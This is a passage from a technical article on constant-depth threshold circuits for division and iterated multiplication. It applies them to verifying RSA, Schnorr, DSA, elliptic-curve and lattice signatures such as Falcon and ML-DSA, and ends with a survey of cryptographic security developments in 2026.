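Beame and colleagues published a first version of their result in 1984. Their gates have at most two inputs, so the depth of their circuits grows with log n, but earlier division circuits were deeper. John Reif then observed that the same method takes constant depth with threshold gates, which put division in TC0.

Their division circuits were uniform only in the weak sense that an ordinary program can generate the circuit for length n in time polynomial in n. Beame and colleagues introduced this condition with hardware in mind. A builder will use the same circuit many times, so it matters little if generating it takes some work. The same holds for a signature check of fixed size. A computer can list the 210,000 primes and multiply them together in seconds, and the way the constants are found doesn't change the circuit's layers or gates.

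The stricter forms of uniformity matter for a different question, which is whether a machine can divide if its working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Allender recounts in *The Division Breakthroughs* that complexity theorists had wondered about this since the 1960s, and did not even know whether such a machine could convert a number from base ten to base two. Such a machine can run a constant-depth threshold circuit if it can also generate the circuit, but generating the division circuit required the product of the primes, which nobody knew how to compute in so little memory.

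Chiu solved the problem in a 1995 master's thesis. The thesis went largely unnoticed until Davida, who had supervised it, and Litow helped turn it into a journal article, published in 2001. Allender, Barrington and Hesse then showed that the simplest kind of uniformity is enough for these circuits if powers modulo a small prime are also available.

William Hesse supplied that missing step the same year with a method for computing aⁱ modulo p. He wrote almost all of the exponent i as a combination of a few numbers close to (p − 1)/d, for several tiny primes d. The power of a for each of those numbers can be found by search, because its dth power is easy to compute. The rest of the exponent is below log² n, which is small enough to handle directly. The whole computation needs only AND, OR and NOT gates in constant depth. In a 2002 journal paper, Hesse, Allender and Barrington combined these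 results to place division and the multiplication of many integers in TC0 under the strictest uniformity condition in common use.

*Corrigendum to “Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division and iterated multiplication”* (Hesse, Allender and Barrington, 2014) withdraws part of Corollary 6.6, which the original paper had presented as an immediate consequence of its main theorem. It does not withdraw the theorem, so the circuits are unaffected.

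Logicians have also asked how much mathematics is needed to prove that the method works. Emil Jeřábek studied this in VTC0, a formal theory of arithmetic limited to objects that TC0 circuits can compute. In *Open induction in a bounded arithmetic for TC^0* (2014), Jeřábek had to add an axiom that the product of any list of integers exists, because nobody knew whether this could be proved in VTC0. The usual proof is circular in such a weak theory, since it uses M, the product of all the primes, before establishing that long products exist. It also relies on every prime having a generator, and proving that seemed to require long products.

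Jeřábek (2021), in *Iterated multiplication in VTC^0*, resolved the circularity by induction. Products up to a certain size are enough to prove that generators exist in slightly more cases, and those generators give slightly larger products, so the induction covers all sizes. VTC^0 can therefore prove that the method for multiplying many integers is correct, and that every division has a quotient and a remainder.

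### Majority depth

Allender, Balaji and Datta give the majority depth of these circuits, which is the largest number of majority gates on any path from input to output. AND, OR and NOT gates aren't counted, as long as their number of layers is constant, so the total depth can be larger than the published figure. A threshold gate with small weights counts as a majority gate, since repeating a wire has the same effect as giving it a larger weight.

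They compare their own circuits, which are uniform in the strictest sense, with earlier ones by Alexis Maciel and Denis Thérien, in which the builder may store any constants that depend only on the input length:

| Problem | Stored constants allowed | Strictly uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying many integers | 3 | 3 |
| Division | 2 | 3 |
| Raising to a power | 2 | 3 |
| Converting remainders to binary | 1 | 3 |

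In the uniform division circuit, the first layer of majority gates finds the remainders of the inputs modulo each prime. AND, OR and NOT gates can raise these small numbers to powers. The second layer adds up the terms of the series and prepares the constants for the conversion, and the third converts the result to binary. If the builder stores the constants, the last layer can add up the terms and convert them at the same time, which reduces the majority depth to 2.

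The seven-layer circuit for multiplying many integers also has a majority depth of 3. Its first three layers add long lists of values. The last four add only three numbers, which AND, OR and NOT gates can do in constant depth. A neural network still needs layers for those gates, so all seven count when fitting the circuit into a network.

Majority depth also doesn't measure circuit size. The uniform division circuit for n-bit numbers uses at least n³ separate sets of primes, each with a product larger than 2^(n³). For 2,048-bit numbers, that is about 10¹⁸ primes. Allender, Balaji and Datta wanted to classify the difficulty of computing single digits of enormous numbers, and any size polynomial in n is enough for that.

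## Modular exponentiation in RSA and discrete-logarithm signatures

Verifying RSA and discrete-logarithm signatures uses modular exponentiation, which means raising a number to a power and keeping the remainder after division by a modulus. Constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply many integers and divide, so modular exponentiation is in TC0 if the exponent is short, or if the base and the modulus are constants. It is often said to be in TC0 without these conditions, but in general the power is too long to write out. For example, a 2,048-bit number raised to a 2,048-bit exponent has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

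| Base | Exponent | Modulus | Method | Depth | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Short | Any | One power, then a remainder | Constant | Checking an RSA signature |
| Constant | Long | Constant | Product of stored powers | Constant | Checking a Schnorr signature |
| Input | Long | Any | Repeated squaring | Grows with the exponent's length | Making an RSA signature |

An exponent is short here if its number of bits grows no faster than log n. Its value is then at most polynomial in n, so the result of the exponentiation, before modular reduction, has only polynomially many digits.

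### RSA with exponent 3

An RSA verification key consists of a modulus N, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. A signature σ on a digest h is valid if σ^e leaves remainder h when divided by N.

With N = 33 = 3 × 11 and e = 3, anyone who knows the primes can work out a signing exponent, such as 7. This exponent works because 3 × 7 = 21 is one more than (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, so raising a number to the 21st power leaves it unchanged modulo 33. To sign the message 4, the signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384, which is 16 modulo 33. The verifier computes 16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4 and recovers the message, 4, as the remainder.

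With a 2,048-bit key, the cube has 6,144 bits. The circuit can square σ in five layers, multiply by σ in another five, and take the remainder modulo N in nine. Comparing the result with the digest, which real schemes pad to the length of N, takes two more. The total is 21 layers and about 150 million gates. The hash function can run in parallel with the cube, so it adds depth only if it needs more layers than the cube does.

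### RSA with exponent 65537

NIST's signature standard requires a public exponent above 65,536, and most keys use 65,537. Exponent 3 has a poor reputation because some programs didn't check all of the padding, which let attackers forge signatures. A circuit that uses exponent 3 and compares all 2,048 bits doesn't have this flaw, but it would not meet the standard.

Since 65537 is 2¹⁶ + 1, a circuit can square σ 16 times and then multiply by σ, taking the remainder after each step. These 17 modular multiplications take 14 layers each. With the comparison, the check has 240 layers and about a billion gates.

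The alternative is to compute σ^65537 in one go, which gives a number of about 134 million bits. Remainders modulo small primes make this easier than it sounds. Modulo a small prime, the circuit can look up the 65537th power in a table. The builder can also shorten the constants that convert the result to binary by reducing them modulo N in advance. Bernstein and Sorenson (2007), in *Modular exponentiation via the explicit Chinese remainder theorem*, represent numbers in a similar way. The steps are:

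1. Find the remainder of σ modulo each small prime (one layer).
2. Look up the power of each remainder (one layer).
3. Write these values in binary (one layer).
4. Add up the shortened constants and correct for the surplus copies of M, the product of the primes (five layers).

The result has the right remainder modulo N and is only slightly longer than N. A final reduction and the comparison bring the total to 19 layers. But the circuit needs about 5.4 million primes, the largest around 93 million, and their tables take about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ gates.

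As a compromise, a much smaller circuit can compute σ^65,536 by starting with σ and raising to the 16th power four times in a row, since 16⁴ is 65,536. Each round takes the eight layers listed above and needs only about 2,600 primes, the largest around 23,000. The circuit doesn't have to reduce the intermediate result fully between rounds, because that result is never more than 16 bits longer than N. After the fourth round, the circuit multiplies by σ, takes the remainder modulo N and compares it with the expected value.

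| Exponent | Method | Layers | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Two multiplications, one remainder | 21 | 150 million |
| 3 | One power, using small primes | 19 | 30 million |
| 65537 | 17 modular multiplications | 240 | 1 billion |
| 65537 | Four 16th powers, one modular multiplication | 48 | 500 million |
| 65537 | One power, using small primes | 19 | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ |

These counts exclude the hash function. The 48-layer circuit also has more wires than the 240-layer one, roughly 12 trillion compared with 4 trillion, unless the builder adds layers to reduce the wire count.

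### Schnorr signatures

Schnorr signatures use a prime modulus p and a number g whose powers repeat after q steps, where q is a prime of about 256 bits. The signing key is an exponent x, and the verification key is y = g^x mod p. Recovering x from y is the discrete logarithm problem, which is easy modulo small primes but hard when p has 2,048 bits.

The signer picks a random k, computes R = g^k mod p, hashes R together with the message to get c, and computes s = k + xc mod q. The signature is R and s. The verifier recomputes c and checks whether g^s × (1/y)^c equals R modulo p.

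The exponents s and c are long, but the bases g and 1/y are constants, so the builder can store g, g², g⁴, g⁸ and so on, and the same powers of 1/y. The bits of s and c then select which stored numbers to multiply.

For example, let p = 23, q = 11, g = 2 and x = 3, so that y is 8. The inverse of 8 modulo 23 is 3, because 8 × 3 = 24. The builder stores these powers modulo 23:

| Power | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
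|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of g = 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| Of 1/y = 3 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 6 |

Suppose the signer picks k = 5, which gives R = 9, and the hash gives c = 4. Then s is 5 + 3 × 4 = 17, or 6 modulo 11. In binary, s is 110, which selects 4 and 16 from the first row, and c is 100, which selects 12 from the second. The product of these three entries is 768 = 33 × 23 + 9, so the check recovers R = 9.

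With 256-bit exponents, this is a product of up to 512 numbers. Storing more powers shortens it. Brickell, Gordon and colleagues (1995) studied this tradeoff for ordinary computers in *Fast Exponentiation with Precomputation*. They report that, for a 160-bit exponent, repeated squaring takes at most 318 multiplications. Storing one power per bit reduces the maximum to 159, and storing 2,751 powers reduces it to 21. For 512 bits of exponent, splitting the bits into 64 groups of eight and storing a number for each group's 255 nonzero values requires 16,320 stored powers and reduces the maximum to 63 multiplications.

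The same table also works for a Schnorr check, whose two exponents have 512 bits in total. One layer of gates decodes the value of each group of bits, which leaves 64 numbers to multiply. The table entries are constants, so the builder can also store their discrete logarithms modulo the small primes. The product and the comparison with R then take about 20 layers and 700 million gates for a 2,048-bit p. Unlike in RSA, the hash must be computed before the product can begin, because its output c is one of the exponents. The hash's layers therefore add to the total.

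### The inverse in DSA

DSA, a related scheme that NIST standardised in the 1990s, is harder to check in few layers because the verifier must compute an inverse. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, and the verifier needs w, the inverse of s modulo q, so that sw leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by q. The circuit then raises g to the power hw and y to the power rw, where h is the digest, by multiplying stored powers as in a Schnorr check.

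The builder cannot store the inverse of s because s is an input, and a table for all 256-bit values would be far too large. Programs usually find inverses with Euclid's algorithm, a chain of divisions in which each step needs the remainder from the one before. Another way is to compute s^(q−2) mod q, which equals the inverse because q is prime. Raising a variable base to this 256-bit exponent takes more than 3,500 layers by squaring one step at a time, and about 500 using 16th powers. A signer can avoid the problem by supplying the inverse, w, with the signature, so that the circuit only has to multiply s by w and check that the result is 1 mod q.

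NIST's 2023 standard no longer approves DSA for making new signatures, though verifiers may still use it to check old ones.

### Adding points on an elliptic curve

Elliptic-curve signatures replace the powers of g with points on a curve. Each point is a pair of coordinates modulo p that satisfies an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Point addition takes the place of multiplication in Schnorr's scheme. Verification adds multiples of two constant points, and the builder can again store these multiples in advance. A 256-bit p is enough for most purposes, so each operation is much smaller than with a 2,048-bit modulus.

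However, the method for multiplying many integers doesn't carry over directly to adding many points. For a product, the circuit can compute the full integer with the help of small primes and reduce it modulo p once at the end. For the sum of two points (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the new coordinates are polynomials in the slope (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). The stored coordinates satisfy the curve's equation only modulo p. If the circuit treated them as ordinary integers, the points would generally not lie on a common curve, and the result of a long sum would depend on the order of the additions.

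A straightforward circuit adds the points in pairs, round by round. Representing each point with three coordinates avoids division, and each addition then needs about two multiplications in sequence. Adding 64 stored points takes six rounds, or about 170 layers. As with multiplying integers in pairs, the depth is not constant. ECDSA, the elliptic-curve version of DSA, also needs the inverse of s, unlike elliptic-curve versions of Schnorr's scheme such as EdDSA.

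### Long exponents and time-lock puzzles

No efficient parallel algorithm for general modular exponentiation was known in the late 1980s. Bernstein and Sorenson later found a parallel algorithm that takes time proportional to n/log log n with polynomially many processors, where n is the total length of the base, exponent and modulus. For three 2,048-bit inputs, log log n is less than 4, so the gain over linear time is small. They compare it with a method by Leonard Adleman and Kireeti Kompella that takes time proportional to log³ n but needs exp(O(√(n log n))) processors. For the same inputs, that is around 10¹²⁰ processors if the unknown constant in the exponent is 1.

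Threshold circuits can handle about log n bits of the exponent per round, in the same way as the 16th powers above. This gives a depth proportional to n/log n, which is slightly better than n/log log n but still far from constant.

AI systems solved many problems in theoretical computer science in 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of OpenAI's results as of October 7, has 40 headings in that field. They include integer multiplication and the Fourier transform, but not modular exponentiation.

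Some cryptography depends on repeated squaring being slow. In 1996, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. Solving the puzzle means computing x^(2^t) mod N, the result of squaring x t times modulo N. The puzzle's maker knows the prime factors of N and can shorten the computation by reducing the exponent 2^t first. Everyone else is supposed to need about t squarings one after another, however many computers they have.

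A constant-depth circuit for general modular exponentiation would break this assumption. It could perform 2,048 squarings at once by taking 2^2048 as the exponent, so a puzzle of a billion squarings would take fewer than 500,000 rounds. Cryptographers' confidence in the puzzles is therefore some evidence that no such circuit exists, but the assumption is unproven. The assumption is also irrelevant to RSA checks, because their exponents are short.

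### Where squaring is easy

Healy and Viola (2005) showed in *Constant-Depth Circuits for Arithmetic in Finite Fields of Characteristic Two* that constant-depth circuits can compute powers with long exponents, even when the base is an input, in finite fields where 1 + 1 = 0. The elements of such a field are polynomials with coefficients 0 and 1, multiplied modulo a fixed polynomial f.

In these fields 2ab is 0, so (a + b)² = a² + b², and squaring a polynomial replaces x with x². For example, (x² + x + 1)² = x⁴ + x² + 1. Squaring i times replaces x with x^(2^i), and the circuit can do this for every i in parallel. It then multiplies the results for which bit i of the exponent is 1, which TC0 circuits can do.

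The remaining difficulty is reducing x^(2^i) modulo f. Healy and Viola chose polynomials for which the powers of x repeat in a short cycle. Modulo x⁶ + x³ + 1, for instance, x⁹ equals 1, so x³² equals x⁵. For any other fixed f, the builder can store the reduced powers. If f is an input, the smallest constant-depth circuits Healy and Viola could give grow exponentially in size with the number of bits in the exponent.

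These fields don't help with signatures, because since 2013 mathematicians have found fast algorithms for discrete logarithms in them. Bernstein and Sorenson credit Joachim von zur Gathen with an efficient parallel algorithm for moduli that have only small prime factors, but this doesn't help with RSA either, because anyone could factor such a modulus.

### RSA after the 2026 factoring records

An attacker who factors N can compute the signing exponent and sign any message, so N must be long enough to make factoring impractical. The factoring record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit challenge number RSA-260. On September 19, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude's help and published both primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). According to the tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026),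 the computation would have taken one graphics processor about 30 years. Weis used up to 2,048 processors over ten days.

The new records came from running a known algorithm, the number field sieve, on graphics processors. By the tracker's estimate, factoring a 1,024-bit modulus would take about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, which is within reach of a large company. A 2,048-bit modulus would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896. The estimate leaves out practical limits such as memory, but they hardly matter with a difference this large.

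*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents found ways to factor 1,024-bit keys and to forge signatures with fewer resources, and that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, 2026) describes an attack on RSA without padding that needs less computing power but is not yet very practical.

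In November, rumours spread that AI had broken RSA. BigGo Finance traced them in *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) to Google papers that proved the running time of the number field sieve without unproven assumptions. The proof doesn't make the algorithm faster. On December 2, United States agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Wang writes in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (2026) that these discoveries concern elliptic curves and do not affect RSA. A builder who wants a small verifier may therefore need to be more cautious about 256-bit curves than about 2,048-bit RSA.

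A large quantum computer could break RSA, Schnorr and elliptic-curve signatures, but nobody has built one. NIST plans to deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Until then, builders who want a wider security margin can use a 4,096-bit RSA key. With exponent 3, verification takes the same number of layers and about four times as many gates.

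## Lattice signatures as modular linear algebra

Lattice signatures avoid the long integers that make RSA checks deep. To check one, a circuit multiplies a matrix by a vector modulo a number q and tests whether the vector is short. In the main schemes, q has 14 to 23 bits. Once the verification key is fixed, the matrix entries are constants and can serve as weights of threshold gates. Lattice schemes are leading candidates to replace RSA and elliptic curves because nobody has found a practical quantum attack on them.

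### Short solutions are hard to find

The short integer solution (SIS) problem is to find a nonzero integer vector z with small entries such that Az = 0 mod q, where A is a matrix of random numbers. For q = 8 and the one-row matrix (3 6 1 5), a solution is (1, 0, 0, 1), because 3 + 5 = 8. Long solutions are easy to find with Gaussian elimination, but nobody knows an efficient way to find a short one if A has hundreds of rows. All the solutions together form a regular grid called a lattice.

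In 2008, Craig Gentry, Chris Peikert and Vinod Vaikuntanathan based a signature scheme on this problem. The verification key is A. A signature on a message m is a short vector s with

As = H(m) mod q,

where H is a hash function that outputs a vector. The signing key is a set of short vectors that A sends to zero. The signer finds some long solution by elimination and uses these vectors to shorten it.

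Forging signatures is at least as hard as solving SIS for A if H is treated as a random oracle, an idealised hash function that returns independent random values. Suppose someone has a program that forges signatures. To solve SIS, they run it and answer its hash queries themselves, picking a short vector s′ for each message m and returning As′ as H(m). When the program outputs a forgery s for m, both As and As′ equal H(m), so A(s − s′) = 0, and s − s′ is short. It is almost certainly not zero, because A maps many short vectors to the same hash, and the hash does not reveal which one was picked.

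The same subtraction endangers the signer. Two different signatures on one digest differ by a short vector that A maps to zero, and an attacker with enough such vectors could use them in place of the signing key. Signers can avoid this by hashing each message with a fresh random string, called a salt.

### The equation in two layers

Suppose the signature is a vector of ℓ bits, which is always short, and the target t is fixed. Each row of A gives a weighted sum S of these bits, between 0 and ℓ(q − 1). The row's equation holds if S is tᵢ, tᵢ + q, tᵢ + 2q or another value in this series, which has at most ℓ values in range. For each such value v, the circuit computes

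[S ≥ v] − [S ≥ v + 1],

which is 1 if S = v and 0 otherwise. An output gate adds up these differences for all n rows and tests whether the total reaches n.

This takes two layers and at most 2nℓ + 1 gates. The number of gates does not depend on q, but the weights go up to q − 1, so they stay small only if q is at most polynomial in n. With 512 rows, 12,288 signature bits and q = 4,096, the circuit has about 12.6 million gates. These are round numbers for illustration, not a recommended parameter set.

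The target can vary. If the hash is in binary, each gate can subtract it within its own weighted sum and test for multiples of q. The check then takes two layers after the hash.

Real signatures have entries such as −37 or 112. The builder can write each entry in binary and multiply the weights by the matching powers of 2. The number of bits limits the size of each entry, but checking a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole vector takes more gates.

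### Products of message and signature bits

David Cash, Dennis Hofheinz, Eike Kiltz and Chris Peikert published a scheme in 2010 whose security proof does not need a random oracle. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, write its check as n equations,

m Aᵢ σ = yᵢ mod q,

where m is a message of k bits, σ is a signature of ℓ bits, and the verification key contains the matrices Aᵢ and the numbers yᵢ. The message is no longer hashed into the target. Instead, its 1s select which rows of each Aᵢ to add up, so every message has its own system of equations. Long messages still need hashing, to bring them down to k bits.

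Expanding the left side gives a weighted sum of products, each multiplying one message bit by one signature bit. Each product takes an AND gate, and everything else is linear. The weights for all n equations form a matrix B with n rows and kℓ columns.

For example, let q = 8, let both targets be 1, and let

B = [3 6 1 5; 5 4 2 7],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. The message is (1, 0). The columns of B belong to the products m₁σ₁, m₁σ₂, m₂σ₁ and m₂σ₂.

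| Signature | Products | Sums | Sums minus targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 9, 9 | 8, 8 | Valid, since both are multiples of 8 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 5 | 2, 4 | Invalid |

This example is so small that (1, 0) is the only message with a valid signature. In a real scheme, ℓ is large enough for every message except all 0s to have many valid signatures. A message of all 0s makes every product 0, so a builder who uses the equations in this form should append a constant 1 to the message.

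### A network with sine neurons

The function sin(πz/q) is 0 at whole numbers z that are multiples of q and nowhere else, so one sine neuron can replace all the tests for an equation. Goldwasser, Kim and their co-authors use this in a four-layer network of sine neurons and perceptrons, which are threshold gates under another name:

1. Perceptrons compute the products of message and signature bits.
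2. For each equation, a sine neuron computes sin(π(S − yᵢ)/q), where S is the weighted sum of the products.
3. Perceptrons test whether each sine is close enough to 0.
4. One perceptron tests whether every equation has passed.

In the example, the signature (1, 1) gives sines of 0 and 0, and (1, 0) gives 0.71 and 1.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe the third step as a single threshold on the absolute value. But one perceptron can't test both whether the sine is too large and whether it is too small, so each equation needs two. The last perceptron then checks 2n outputs instead of n. Alternatively, doubling the sine's frequency and shifting it by a quarter period makes the neuron's output 1 at multiples of q and lower everywhere else, so one perceptron per equation is enough.

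The network accepts signatures whose sums are slightly off their targets. This is safe as long as the tolerance is at most αq, for some constant α below 1/2, because a forger cannot find a signature that brings every sum that close. The tolerance also allows for small rounding errors.

For 256-bit messages and the illustrative sizes above, the network has about 3.1 million neurons, nearly all of which compute the products. Precision may be a bigger problem than size. The sums can reach 13 billion, where neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1,024 apart, a quarter of q. The builder would need to use more precise numbers or reduce the sums in stages.

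### Three layers of threshold gates

The sine neurons are not essential. A circuit can compute the products in one layer and then use the two-layer circuit for fixed targets, with the products in place of the signature bits. This takes three layers and at most

kℓ + 2nkℓ + 1

gates. In the example, the first sum is at most 15, so it can equal 1 or 9. The second is at most 18, so it can equal 1, 9 or 17. Each of these five values needs two tests, which makes 15 gates with the four AND gates and the output gate. For the signature (1, 1), both sums are 9, and each row contributes 1 to the output gate, which has threshold 2. For (1, 0), the sums are 3 and 5, and the rows contribute nothing.

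With the illustrative sizes, the circuit has about 3.2 billion gates and 10¹⁶ wires, because every test reads all 3.1 million products. Reducing each message bit's share of the sum modulo q in the first layer cuts this to about 1.6 billion gates and 20 trillion wires, still in three layers. The tests for each share read only the signature and that one message bit, and a large weight on the message bit keeps them at 0 when the bit is 0. The second layer then handles 256 remainders per equation instead of 3.1 million products.

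A circuit with two layers of small-weight gates cannot be small for every possible key. If Aᵢ has q/2 along its diagonal and 0 everywhere else, and yᵢ is 0, the equation tests the parity of the bitwise AND of message and signature. Hajnal and colleagues showed that computing this parity in two such layers takes exponentially many gates. Real keys are random, and a smaller circuit might exist for them.

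Goldwasser and colleagues take q to be a power of two. A very small power would be insecure if the signatures are long. For q = 4, an attacker can split the signature bits into groups of n + 1. In each group, elimination modulo 2 finds a set of columns whose sum is even in every row. The attacker then halves these sums and solves another system modulo 2 to choose which sets to include. The attack needs roughly n² signature bits. Each further factor of 2 in q multiplies that number by about n, so with n = 512 and q = 4,096 the attack would need signatures of about 10³² bits.

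### Falcon-512

Falcon is a practical version of the scheme by Gentry, Peikert and Vaikuntanathan. NIST selected it for standardisation under the name FN-DSA. Falcon uses a structured lattice, whose matrix follows a pattern, so a short key can describe the matrix.

The pattern comes from polynomials. Falcon-512 works with polynomials of 512 coefficients modulo q = 12,289, and replaces x⁵¹² by −1 wherever it appears. A smaller case, where x² becomes −1, shows the effect:

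(3 + 5x)(a + bx) = (3a − 5b) + (5a + 3b)x.

Multiplying by 3 + 5x is the same as multiplying by the matrix [3 −5; 5 3], whose second column is the first shifted by one place with one sign changed. Likewise, Falcon's verification key, a polynomial h with 512 coefficients, represents a matrix with 262,144 entries. Perlner explains in *FIPS 206 Status Update* that h is the quotient of two secret polynomials with small coefficients.

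A signature consists of a salt and a polynomial s₂. The verifier does the following:

1. Hash the salt and the message to a polynomial c.
2. Compute s₁ = c − s₂h mod q, with coefficients between −q/2 and q/2.
3. Accept if the squares of all 1,024 coefficients of s₁ and s₂ add up to at most 34,034,726.

Since s₁ + s₂h = c, this is the equation As = H(m) again, with s₁ and s₂ together as the short vector. The signature can leave out s₁ because the verifier can compute it. A random s₂ almost never passes, because the squared coefficients of s₁ alone would sum to about 6.4 billion on average, roughly 190 times the limit.

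Programs speed up multiplication by h with a number-theoretic transform, a version of the Fourier transform modulo q. A circuit with a fixed key doesn't need the transform, because multiplication by a constant polynomial is a weighted sum. According to Perlner, FN-DSA keys will contain h in transformed form, so the builder has to undo the transform once. Perlner also notes that verification needs no floating-point arithmetic, although signing does.

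Most of the gates are for steps that are not linear. The hash function supplies a stream of 16-bit numbers, from which Falcon discards any above 61,444 and keeps the first 512 of the rest. With 700 numbers, the chance of running out is negligible. If the coefficients of s₂ arrive as 12-bit numbers, the check takes six layers after the hash:

1. Test which of the 700 numbers are small enough.
2. For each position in the stream, count how many numbers have passed so far.
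3. Use these counts to copy the first 512 accepted numbers into c. This takes about 6 million gates, including the first two layers.
4. Reduce the coefficients of c − s₂h modulo q. Choosing weights between −q/2 and q/2 keeps the sums small, so each coefficient needs at most about 3,100 tests, or 1.6 million in total.
5. Square the coefficients. For s₁, the circuit tests how far each one is from 0 and adds up odd numbers, since 3² is 1 + 3 + 5, for example. This takes 6.3 million gates. The coefficients of s₂ are already in binary, and 66 AND gates for each are enough.
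6. Compare the sum of the squares with the limit.

The total is about 14 million gates and 160 billion wires. The fourth and fifth layers can be merged, because the square of a remainder is also a function of a single weighted sum. This saves one layer but takes up to 19 billion gates. Perlner writes that FN-DSA will also limit the size of each coefficient. The circuit can enforce this on s₁ without new gates, because the fifth-layer tests already detect large coefficients and the builder can give those tests enough weight to exceed the limit on their own.

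By comparison, the RSA check with exponent 3 takes 19 layers and 30 million gates, also without the hash. But a Falcon verifier can't compute the hash in parallel with the algebra, because s₁ depends on c.

### ML-DSA-44

NIST (2024) released ML-DSA as a finished standard in August 2024, along with two others. Its design is closer to Schnorr's scheme than to Falcon, with short vectors in place of exponents.

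The verification key describes a 4 × 4 matrix A of polynomials and a vector t = As₁ + s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are secret and short. The polynomials have 256 coefficients modulo q = 8,380,417, and x²⁵⁶ becomes −1. The signer picks a random short vector y, rounds Ay to its leading digits w₁, and hashes w₁ together with the message. The hash determines a polynomial c with 39 coefficients equal to 1 or −1 and the rest 0. The main part of the signature is z = y + cs₁. The verifier can then compute

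Az − ct = Ay − cs₂.

Because cs₂ is small, this is close to Ay, and the verifier can recover w₁ by rounding. The verifier then checks whether hashing w₁ with the message gives the hash in the signature.

To shorten the key, the standard drops the last 13 bits of each coefficient of t. The missing bits can push a value across a rounding boundary, so the signature includes a hint, one bit per coefficient, that marks where the verifier must move to the neighbouring value. The verifier also checks whether every coefficient of z is below 130,994 in absolute value and whether the hint contains at most 80 ones.

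| | Falcon-512 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus q | 12,289 | 8,380,417 |
| Coefficients per polynomial | 512 | 256 |
| Verification key | 897 bytes | 1,312 bytes |
| Signature | 666 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| Shortness test | One limit on the sum of all squares | A limit on each coefficient |

The key and signature sizes for Falcon are those that PQ Crypto Registry's *FN-DSA* lists for the standard's 512 version.

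Once the key is fixed, the builder can expand A from the key's 32-byte seed in advance, so the circuit doesn't have to make the many hash function calls this requires. Multiplying z by A and c by the shortened t then becomes a single constant linear map. Each of its 1,024 outputs is a weighted sum of about 19,000 input bits.

The circuit reduces these sums modulo q in one layer, with at most 9.7 million gates. Rounding leaves only 44 possible values. A second layer finds the interval containing each remainder, and a third combines the interval with the hint bit to produce the binary digits of w₁. The second and third layers together need about 270,000 gates. The tests on z and on the hint can run in parallel and need about 2,000 gates.

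The algebra is therefore as shallow as Falcon's, but ML-DSA needs more hashing. The circuit has to run SHAKE, the hash function in both schemes, once to expand the short hash in the signature into c and again, after the algebra is finished, to hash w₁. The standard also places the 39 nonzero coefficients of c by a series of swaps, each of which can depend on earlier ones. A circuit that performs the swaps one by one needs dozens of extra layers.

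| Part of the check | Falcon-512 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant linear map | 512 outputs | 1,024 outputs |
| Remainders modulo q | 1 layer, 1.6 million gates | 1 layer, 9.7 million gates |
| Shortness | 2 layers, 6.3 million gates | In parallel, 2,000 gates |
| Rounding and hints | None | 2 layers, 270,000 gates |
| Hashes that must run in sequence | 1 | 2 |

### Security in December 2026

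Several attacks on structured lattices appeared in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that was a candidate for standardisation. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry refuted Simon's broader claim in August. They proved that the algorithm cannot work, so a better analysis would not fix it.

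On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some problems on module lattices, the structured lattices behind ML-DSA. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found the algorithm. The affected problems include versions of learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations modulo q whose right-hand sides contain small errors. Recovering an ML-DSA signing key from the verification key is a problem of this kind.

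The algorithm's running time depends on the degree n, which is the number of coefficients in each polynomial, and the rank, which is the number of polynomials in a vector. For a fixed rank, the time is n^(O(log n)), which is quasi-polynomial and grows far more slowly than an exponential. But the time also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), estimates that using the algorithm against ML-DSA-44 would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even under assumptions that favour the attacker. By comparison, the time for n = 256 would be only 2⁶⁴ steps if the hidden constants were 1 and the rank didn't matter. CIRG includes several cryptographers whom Anthropic briefed in advance. Older attacks need far fewer operations but are still infeasible.

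ML-DSA reaches its higher security levels by raising the rank and keeping n at 256, so the new algorithm gains little as the security level rises. FN-DSA instead doubles n from 512 to 1,024, so future improvements to the algorithm could matter more for FN-DSA. But *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) concludes that neither scheme is broken and that users do not need to do anything yet.

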